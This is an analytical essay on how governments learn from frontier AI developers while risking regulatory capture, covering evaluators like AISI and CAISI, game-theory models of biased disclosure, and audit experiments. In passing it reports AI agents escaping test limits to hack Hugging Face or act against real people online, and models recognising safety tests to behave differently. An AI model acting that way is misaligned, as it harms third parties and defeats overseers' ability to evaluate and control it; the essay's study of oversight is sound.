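# Can regulators learn alongside frontier AI developers without adopting their view of risk?

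## How governments learn from AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments want to know what those models can do, for instance whether they could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The companies have much of that knowledge, so officials hire people who have worked for a developer, test models before release with the developer's help, and supervise trials of new products. But the developers stand to gain or lose a great deal from officials' decisions, and it is an open question whether a government can learn from developers and still judge the risk for itself.

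Officials have to rely on what AI developers know because they cannot check it themselves, a position philosophers call epistemic dependence. Such dependence is common, as when patients rely on radiologists, and philosophers have argued at length about when this kind of trust is reasonable. The officials' case is harder because the experts they rely on are also the ones they are examining.

### What developers know

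According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of the model, but the gaps make risk harder to judge. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous biological knowledge, but an official who does not know what the data contained cannot tell whether the developer filtered it.

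Regulators can see even less of unreleased models, because a model used only by a company's own staff generates no user reports, press coverage or scrutiny from rivals. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined European and American rules and concluded that regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. These may be the models that matter most, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell and often run versions that comply with any request. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that safeguards were often missing on models inside the labs (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in the law. A regulator must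 know that the law covers a model before it can demand documents about it, but the facts that would settle this (computing power, capabilities, uses) are in those documents.

News of accidents also tends to come from the developer. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. A UK Parliament committee then asked the minister for AI in a letter what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In the US, Kwon and Casper report that New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, that California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, and that both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send both states quarterly summaries of the risks from internal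 use. These summaries leave out the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to verify the summaries.

To find these things out for itself, a government would need a lot of money and expert staff. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that continued. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States. It also cites an older point from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former US trade commissioner, that knowledge of an industry is scattered among its firms, takes a long time to collect and goes out of date as the industry changes. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected much of the most advanced testing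 to stay inside the companies permanently, and argued that governments should therefore build enough capacity to audit it.

Legal powers would remove some of this dependence. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test on people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) traces such powers to an earlier decision about what firms in the industry must do, which determines what the government has a right to see. Governments have mostly not made that decision for AI. Even with these powers, inspectors could not learn everything officials would like to know, because developers themselves cannot always predict how a new model will behave or give a firm numerical assurance that it will avoid a particular harm. On those questions developers are also guessing, though with better information than officials have.

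### Three channels

**Hiring and secondments.** A developer's staff know things that are never written down, such as which tests they trust and which safeguards broke during development. A government can gain this knowledge by hiring them or through secondments, temporary postings in which the original employer often keeps paying the salary. Officials can also spend time at a company. Low public pay makes recruitment harder, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with drawing top technical staff into government for less than the private sector offers. The drawback is that people bring their habits of judgement along with their knowledge, and secondees normally expect to return to their employer. The wider movement of people between jobs in regulation and jobs in the regulated industry is called the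 revolving door.

In **joint testing**, a public body plans or runs tests of a model together with its developer, often with pre-deployment access (permission to test before public release). The developer frequently provides a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and the developer can use the results to fix weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Testers learn a good deal about the model they test, but not how the company trained it or what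 else the company is running.

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which firms try a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Financial regulators developed the idea, and the EU's AI Act extends it to AI. The regulator can watch a product in use and see where its rules fit badly. Because firms apply to join, they choose what the regulator sees. Sandboxes suit applications, such as a tool that scores loan applicants, better than they suit the training of a frontier model, so the evidence from finance applies only partly to frontier AI.

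### Testing is not licensing

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules on firms. The two bodies that work most closely with frontier developers lack that power, so "government evaluator" is a better name for them. AISI, a directorate of a British ministry, has no legal power to make a company share a model. In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it did not wish "to mandate requirements for frontier developers". CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and works through voluntary agreements. It was the US AI Safety Institute until NIST (2025) announced its conversion. It has since been renamed CAISSI, in line with President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). Besides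 testing, its duties include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and New York requires large developers to register with its financial services department. These regulators have the legal powers that the evaluators lack, but they learn about models largely from the paperwork that developers file.

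The difference affects how free each body is to reach conclusions that developers dislike. An evaluator that relies on goodwill might lose its information by giving offence, while a regulator that can compel disclosure would not. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount how AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House asked American labs to hold them back until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The episode did not stem from a dispute over AISI's findings, but it showed how easily access can stop. The difference also means that a model's release after testing by AISI or CAISI should not be taken as approval by either body, because neither has the power to refuse a release.

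### What a view of risk contains

Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a company should release a model. A view of risk consists of four separate judgements, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

One choice is which harms count. The British minister responsible for AISI made this choice, which no experiment could have settled, in a 2025 letter held among the UK Parliament's papers. The minister excluded work on bias and discrimination from AISI's task and directed it to "the most serious risks posed by the technology", giving priority to national security.

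Officials also have no instrument for checking estimates of how likely the harms are. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could threaten the survival of humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He also stressed that he thought the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*.

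People also disagree about what evidence is enough to establish a risk. CAISI's remit is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On a strict reading of that phrase, a test in which a model writes working attack code would count as evidence, but an argument about what models may do two years from now would not.

The last question is how much risk is acceptable. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger already posed by existing models and other technologies. This standard becomes easier to meet as other models grow more dangerous. A government could reasonably prefer a fixed limit on risk, but it would currently struggle to impose one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating the decisions developers make before release about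 which risks to accept.

A developer's expertise is mainly in assessing how likely harms are and the evidence for them. Its engineers have no special knowledge of which harms the public should care about, or of how much danger it should accept for the benefits. A government can therefore rely on a developer's test results without giving up much, but if it also adopts the developer's threshold, it lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

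### Persuaded, deferring or absorbed

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching the point of developing itself with little or no human involvement. He had formed this impression in conversations with AISI and the leaders of AI labs, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that AISI had written to him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this remained highly uncertain. Two days before the hearing he had also spoken to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind.

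The public statements fit three explanations. Good evidence may have persuaded the government, since AISI had three years of its own test results. Or officials may have taken the labs' word for how much AI now speeds up their research, which outsiders can hardly measure. Officials may also have absorbed the developers' framing, and come to see self-improvement as the central danger because the people they talk to see it that way. Self-improvement was Hubinger's stated worry as well.

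A regulator that absorbs a developer's framing of risk comes close to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the interests of the regulated firms over the public's. This can happen without bribery. In information capture, firms control what the regulator knows and how problems are framed. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and personal ties, as when an official comes to see the company's scientists as colleagues and its critics as amateurs. An official who merely defers to a developer is not yet captured and may still decide in the public interest if the developer is honest, but risks being misled if it is not. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares AI firms to banks, which tend to game their supervisors' stress tests, and suggests that AI firms may have similar room to shape what they share.

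Checking whether the government ever reaches a conclusion the developer does not welcome, and whether it changes its mind on evidence the developer did not supply, can help to tell these outcomes apart.

| What happened | Unwelcome conclusions | Response to evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence persuaded the government | It reaches them when the evidence points that way | It revises its view if the evidence is good |
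| The government deferred | Rare, and confined to matters it can check | It revises its view once someone gives it the means to check |
| The government absorbed the framing | It may find faults in a model, but does not dispute which harms matter or how much risk is acceptable | It sets the evidence aside as beside the point |

Both observations need qualifying. A company that wants to fix its security holes has reason to welcome a list of them, and NIST counts "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of CAISI's agreements. A conclusion is unwelcome if it delays a release, contradicts a safety claim the developer has published, or raises a harm the developer had left out. Alarm is not a sign of independence either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", so Anthropic had no reason to resent Burnham's warning,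 however grave it was.

Evaluators can produce some evidence themselves, without a developer having to supply it. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The test for officials is whether such a finding then changes a judgement they had earlier taken from a developer.

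If a regulator always agrees with a developer, that says little about whether it has adopted the developer's view of risk, since the developer may have been right each time. Judging this takes a series of cases and conclusions that outsiders can read. In the United States, outsiders often can't read them. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The underlying executive order provides for a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside party can catch errors in this process. Outsiders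 also can't see whether the agency ever disagreed with a developer, or on what grounds.

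## What theory says about learning from an interested expert

An official who can't check a developer's claim about a model still has to decide whether to believe it. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that the usual advice for being rational, to study the evidence and make up your own mind, is often bad.

### When it is rational to defer

Hardwig gives the example of laetrile, a supposed cancer cure. A layperson who hears from a cancer researcher that laetrile doesn't work has no evidence about the drug itself, but may have evidence that the researcher is reliable, such as their training and years of work on the question. Hardwig considers this a good reason to believe the researcher. A layperson who instead read a few papers and reached their own verdict would replace a well-tested belief with a crude one. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a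 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had calculated a given number in it.

Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts has limits that matter for regulators. A chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a claim by finding out who else believes it. An official therefore gains little by deferring to a developer who is also guessing. Hardwig also confined the argument to claims for which there is evidence, so it probably doesn't cover how much risk the public should accept.

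*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a paper about programmers inside companies, similarly distinguishes between relying on people's technical work and trusting their judgement of its ethical significance. According to the paper, managers who listen to programmers only on technical matters may miss ethical problems that the programmers have noticed. Officials could likewise miss warnings if they ignored everything a developer's staff thought about values.

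In the most important exception, Hardwig allowed a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is hiding a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Scientists can worry less about each other's motives because they can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits, which a layperson can't do. An AI developer has a stake in the outcome, so Hardwig's argument doesn't support an official who simply takes the developer's word. An evaluator who can rerun the developer's tests is closer to a colleague than to a layperson, at least on the questions those tests can settle.

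An official could also ask other experts about the developer. Hardwig thinks this refines the official's dependence on experts but doesn't end it. If the experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend belief where possible. Regulators often can't wait, because the company may release the model in the meantime.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argued that frontier AI lacks the social supports that make this kind of trust reasonable. Outsiders can normally judge experts indirectly, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested looking at how an expert fares in argument with rivals, whether other experts agree, how often the expert has been right and whether they have a conflict of interest. Rost thinks these checks fail for the most advanced AI, which has no community of peers and builds its track record in tests it can learn to game. Rost cites research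 in which models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy.

But Rost writes about trust in AI systems, while officials mostly have to decide whether to trust the people who build them. Those people do have peers at rival companies, universities and government evaluators who can spot a weak safety argument, so Goldman's checks partly work. Rivals can criticise a published test, though they can't examine a competitor's unreleased model. Agreement among developers is weaker evidence than agreement among, say, astronomers, because developers share commercial interests as well as methods. Developers also have short track records, and they write much of those records themselves. Every developer fails the test for conflicts of interest. Governments could improve some of this, for instance by recording a developer's predictions about a model before release and later comparing them with what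 happened.

Rost's argument is more worrying when applied to what developers can know. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may mislead the developer as well as the regulator, and then neither has the evidence. Rost also hypothesises more broadly that disclosure stops working as AI systems outgrow their overseers, based on one person's ratings of six cases.

### How much a biased adviser will reveal

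Suppose the developer has the evidence and the only problem is its motive. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a better-informed adviser wants a somewhat different decision than the listener does, the adviser will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In a simple version of the problem, the risk from an AI model, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows θ and sends the regulator a message, and the regulator then chooses an estimate, a. The regulator wants the estimate to equal θ, so its loss is (a − θ)². The developer wants the estimate to be lower than θ by an amount b, so its loss is (a − (θ − b))². The regulator knows b but cannot check the message.

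The developer can't credibly report a precise figure in this setting. Suppose the true risk is 0.60 and the developer wants the regulator to believe it is 0.05 lower (b = 0.05). If the regulator believed every figure, the developer would report 0.55. A regulator who expected this would add 0.05 back, so the developer would report 0.50 instead, and this would continue until the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

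Vague reports can survive. If the developer can only call the risk low, medium or high, understating it means dropping a whole category, which may pull the estimate down further than the developer wants. For the categories to hold, a developer whose risk falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side. The regulator answers each message with the midpoint of its category. At a boundary θᵢ, the developer's preferred estimate must therefore lie halfway between the two neighbouring midpoints:

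θᵢ − b = ½ [ (θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2 + (θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

This rearranges to

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁) − 4b

so each category is narrower than the one below it by 4b. When b is 1/20, the difference is 0.2. Three categories then fit between 0 and 1: low runs from 0 to 0.533, medium from 0.533 to 0.867, and high from 0.867 to 1. A fourth would need a negative width. Before the message, the variance of the risk is 1/12, or about 0.083. Afterwards it averages about 0.016, so the messages have removed about 81% of the regulator's uncertainty, measured as variance.

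This is the most informative equilibrium, or arrangement in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. There is always also an uninformative one, in which the developer says nothing of substance and the regulator ignores whatever it says. The amount of information the regulator gets falls quickly as the developer's bias grows.

| Developer's bias, b | Distinct messages | Boundaries between them | Variance removed |
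|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.533 and 0.867 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.9 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The categories also differ in width. With b at 1/20, "low" covers more than half the range, while "high" covers a band only 0.133 wide. An official should therefore learn less from a developer's reassurance than from its admission of a danger. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) identifies errors in the original proof but confirms the theorem.

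All of this depends on the regulator knowing b. Suppose the regulator thinks b is 1/20 when it is really 1/5. The regulator still takes "medium" to mean a risk between 0.533 and 0.867. The developer does best by reporting "low" whenever the risk is below 0.683 and "medium" otherwise, so it never reports "high". The regulator's estimates then average 0.40, although the true average is 0.50. In the 13% of cases where the risk is above 0.867, the regulator is wrongly certain that it is lower.

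This deceived regulator has a smaller average squared error (0.039) than one who knows that b is 1/5 (0.061), because the developer's messages to the trusting regulator divide the range more evenly. But the model treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, and with a dangerous technology, underestimates are likely to do more harm.

Officials dealing with AI developers don't know b, and may not even know its sign. A company in a hurry to launch would like a low estimate of the risk, while one that sells itself on safety, or expects strict rules to burden its rivals more, might prefer a high one. The same company could want officials to worry more about biological weapons and less about some harm it is already causing.

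The model also assumes that the regulator can't check anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with another family of models, in which people can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. In that case, a regulator that knows a developer ran a test can assume that a missing result was bad, which gives the developer a reason to hand over all but the worst results. Joint testing makes some of a developer's claims checkable in this way. The regulator can't draw this inference if it doesn't know that the test, or the AI model, exists, as Kwon and Casper found with internal models.

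### When a second opinion adds little

A government can also make its own assessment and compare it with the developer's. The value of doing so depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each assessment equals the true risk plus an error with variance σ², and that the correlation between the two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

¼ (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and a second assessor halves the variance. If ρ is 0.8, a second assessor reduces the variance by only a tenth, to 0.9σ². Adding more assessors of the same kind hardly helps, because the variance with n assessors is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which stays above 0.8σ² however many the government hires.

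Shared errors also make the two assessments look more convincing. The gap between them has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the typical gap shrinks from 1.41σ when the errors are unrelated to 0.63σ when their correlation ρ is 0.8. An outsider who sees the developer and the evaluator reach nearly the same figure might think they have confirmed each other, when they may only have used the same method. If both are also biased in the same direction, averaging their figures does not remove the bias.

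The figure of 0.8 is an illustration, but errors in AI testing could plausibly become correlated. An evaluator might borrow the developer's test questions, take its advice on how to draw out a model's abilities, or hire people who learned to test models there. A model that hides an ability from one set of testers may well hide it from the other.

Borrowing methods has advantages, since a new evaluator might otherwise do the tests badly. But a crude independent check can help a surprising amount. Suppose an assessor's errors are unrelated to the developer's but typically three times as large. If the government weights the two assessments by their accuracy, the variance falls to 0.9σ², the same as with the equally skilled assessor when ρ is 0.8.

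Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends thinking for oneself as an ideal for people who serve as experts to others. One reason to want this of government evaluators is to keep ministers from counting the same opinion twice. A minister can sensibly defer to an evaluator, but if the evaluator has deferred to the developer, the minister will hear the developer's opinion from both and may treat it as two independent opinions.

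### When the regulator's own judgement shifts

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator has fixed aims and treats the developer's messages with the right amount of suspicion. Kwak (2014) argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that contact with an industry can change both. He wanted to explain why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before the crash of 2008. He doubted that self-interest was the only reason, since many officials seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public.

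He described three ways in which an industry can sway officials without bribes or good arguments. One is identity, because people trust those they see as members of their own group, even when the group means little. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, for example, trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than they trusted other trainees. In 2010 an executive at a large financial institution mistook an official from the agency that regulated it for a visitor from the new consumer protection bureau. The official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

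Status can also influence regulators. In one experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz but more or less at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. Bank regulators faced a more serious version of this when banks proposed to set their own safety margins using new statistical models. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a theory backed by famous economists.

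Relationships also matter, because it is harder to act against the interests of someone you meet regularly. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman felt more sympathy for US Treasury officials after meeting them, and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak, who went to a similar meeting, noted that cookies were the only material benefit on offer.

Kwak's account can be restated in terms of the strategic model, where the bias b is the gap between what the developer wants and what the regulator wants. A regulator that gradually adopts the developer's aims closes this gap, so the developer no longer has a reason to be vague and can report the exact risk. Anyone who judged the relationship by how much the regulator had learned would call it a success, because the regulator ends up fully informed, but it makes the decision that the developer would have made. Another kind of captured regulator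 keeps its own aims but comes to think of the developer as a friend, so it underestimates b and gets the misleading messages described earlier.

Cultural capture may also be harder to undo than bribery. Kwak points out that a self-interested regulator would accept a better offer from the other side. A regulator who adopts a view partly because people they admire hold it often can't tell where the view came from, so neither money nor argument easily changes their mind.

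However, it may be useful for regulators to be somewhat open to influence. *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) models an interest group that produces more information when it has a chance of winning the official over. In that model, a government does best to appoint someone whom the industry can persuade but who starts out more opposed to the industry than the government is. For AI, this would favour hiring open-minded sceptics over both enthusiasts and people whom no evidence could move.

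Cultural capture is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Most of the experiments Kwak cites involve small sums and people who aren't regulators, although psychologists have since studied bank examiners directly. In finance there were also other explanations, such as presidents appointing officials already committed to deregulation. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. He conceded this to his critics again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016).

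He expects the risk of cultural capture to be greatest where regulators resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, where the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, and where the issues are technical. Frontier AI fits much of this description, which is a good reason to look for cultural capture there, though it doesn't show that any has occurred.

### Adding a third party

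If the close contact that helps regulators learn also exposes them to capture, a government might keep the contact and add someone to watch it. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They began with a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies were more cooperative if they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited many inspectors from the industry. They noticed that capture and corruption also grow under these conditions. Government testing of frontier AI meets several of these conditions.

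They still thought cooperation was worth protecting, and used an example from the political scientist John Scholz to show why. In it, a factory and a regulator can each act in good faith or adversarially. The figures are illustrative.

| | Sulphur removed | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 tons | $2 million |
| The firm evades while the regulator is lenient | 50 tons | $1 million |
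| The regulator insists on the letter of the rules although the firm has cooperated | 125 tons | $4 million |
| Both play hard | 75 tons | $3 million |

A regulator and a firm both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. If they expect to deal with each other for years, the threat of retaliation can keep both cooperating. A captured regulator stops retaliating, so the firm can then evade the rules without penalty.

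Ayres and Braithwaite did not think all capture was harmful. A regulator who has come to care somewhat about a firm's costs will be less tempted to make new demands of it after it has cooperated, which they called efficient capture. They wanted to prevent the sympathy that leads a regulator to overlook cheating. The usual precautions, such as rotating inspectors and leaving them little discretion, make capture harder but also hinder cooperation.

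Their answer was tripartism, which gives a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, sit in on negotiations, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. A firm that had won over its inspector would still face someone able to punish it. In a unionised workplace, for instance, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, receive a copy of the report, and could pursue a case the inspector had dropped. Most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines.

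The proposal would need changes before it could work for frontier AI. Giving the group the same right to prosecute as the regulator would achieve nothing alongside AISI or CAISI, because neither can prosecute. The right to information is more promising but riskier, because the details of a test on biological weapons could help someone build a weapon. Developers who share models voluntarily might also share less if a critic were present. The group would need its own technical experts. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that tripartism fails when the weaker party has no independent power or knowledge, and suggested that the state pay for consultants.

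In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the approach, Braithwaite says that regulation without a third party "will be captured and corrupted by money power". The original argument can't support a claim that strong. In *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier article version of the argument, Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it held.

One objection is that an industry can capture the public-interest group too. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for not taking the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and concludes that their reforms are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. Kwak's mechanisms lend the objection some support, because the group's experts would spend their days in the same meetings as the evaluator's staff and might well have trained and worked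 in the same places.

Ayres and Braithwaite had anticipated the problem. Appointing a guardian to watch each guardian would never end, so they proposed to make the position contestable. Other groups would have access to the same information and could try to replace a group that had grown too comfortable. One of the two had seen something similar at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which in the early 1980s could staff only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It turned down some other invitations but asked for the drafts and minutes, so that those committees knew it might step in later.

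That worked because the federation could read the papers. If a government cleared only one group to see confidential test results, rival groups could not tell whether it had become too lenient, and the public would have to trust that group much as it now has to trust the evaluator.

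## Experiments on auditors and bank examiners

Economists have tested parts of this theory on pollution auditors in India, whom they assigned at random. They have also tested parts of it on bank examiners in the United States, by studying rules and reorganisations that changed a bank's examiner for reasons mostly unrelated to the bank's condition. These studies come closer than most to separating the effect of the examiner from the effect of the firm's condition.

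### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories. Under the ordinary system, a factory paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

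The researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a factory couldn't choose a lenient auditor or reward one. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures best matched the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

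Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also visited factories that had stayed in the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other particles from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed a factory complying with the law. The new arrangements cut such false readings by about 80%.

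Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Those firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory in the new scheme. They wrote what suited whoever controlled their income. If the auditors had come to share their clients' view of pollution, they would have carried it from one factory to the next. The trial is therefore strong evidence about incentives, but little evidence about the slower change in beliefs that Kwak called cultural capture.

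The factories in the scheme also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations less than at the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders. It rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but for readings more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from honest reports. The size of the average fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

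Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the changes produced the effect, and they suspect that each depended on the others. Auditors might have taken the higher pay without doing better work if nobody was checking, and re-checks would have had less effect if a reputation for leniency still brought in business. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped, since reported pollution in the scheme jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when that pay began, but the researchers did not randomise that part. They also warn that the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

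### Two examiners for the same bank

Bank examiners are public employees, so a bank can't sack one for giving it a bad report, but examiners can still differ in how strictly they apply the same rules. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found a way to measure this in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Since the mid-1990s, many state-chartered American banks have alternated between state and federal examiners, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The bank does not choose whose turn it is, and there is no reason to expect it to be in worse shape when the federal examiners arrive.

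Both kinds of examiner give the bank a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance or block a merger. Agarwal and colleagues studied ratings from 1996 to 2010 and identified which examiners had made each change.

| Banks | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
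|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
| Other state-chartered banks | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades at their next examinations. State and federal ratings differed most on management, the part that depends most on the examiner's judgement. After federal examinations, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital, though these effects were small. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination was due.

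A difference between examiners doesn't show which of them is right. Agarwal and colleagues think the states were too lenient, because bank failures were more common where the gap was wide. For individual banks, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of serious trouble later. Because some banks may just be hard to judge, they controlled for disagreement in either direction. But they accept that this evidence is not causal, and that the best number of troubled banks is not zero.

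They attribute the leniency more to loyalty to a place than to personal gain. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half. State officials may have worried about what a harsh rating would do to local jobs and lending. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training and had examiners with more experience.

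The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. They used online CVs to work out how often each state's examiners moved into finance. Regulators were stricter in states with more such moves, perhaps because those states had better examiners. An earlier draft by Agarwal and colleagues had attributed part of the difference between states to regulatory capture, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation. It used measures such as convictions of officials and rankings of state integrity laws, which would not detect an examiner who had come to admire the bankers.

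This study provides much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment about the effect of who pays. State agencies charge banks for supervision, while the two federal agencies do not charge for these examinations, and state examiners were more lenient with larger banks, which pay higher fees. But larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to move to another regulator, and any of these could explain the leniency.

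### Distance and lost staff

If local ties make examiners lenient, moving them further away might make banks safer, but it might also leave the examiners knowing less. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. These changes made the banks more likely to fail.

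Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, followed banks affected by the closures into the financial crisis of 2008–09 and found larger loan losses and more failures. In their account, nearby supervisors make banks recognise losses sooner, limit large cash payouts, and give advice that improves a bank's returns for the risk it takes. Close contact can therefore benefit the firm too.

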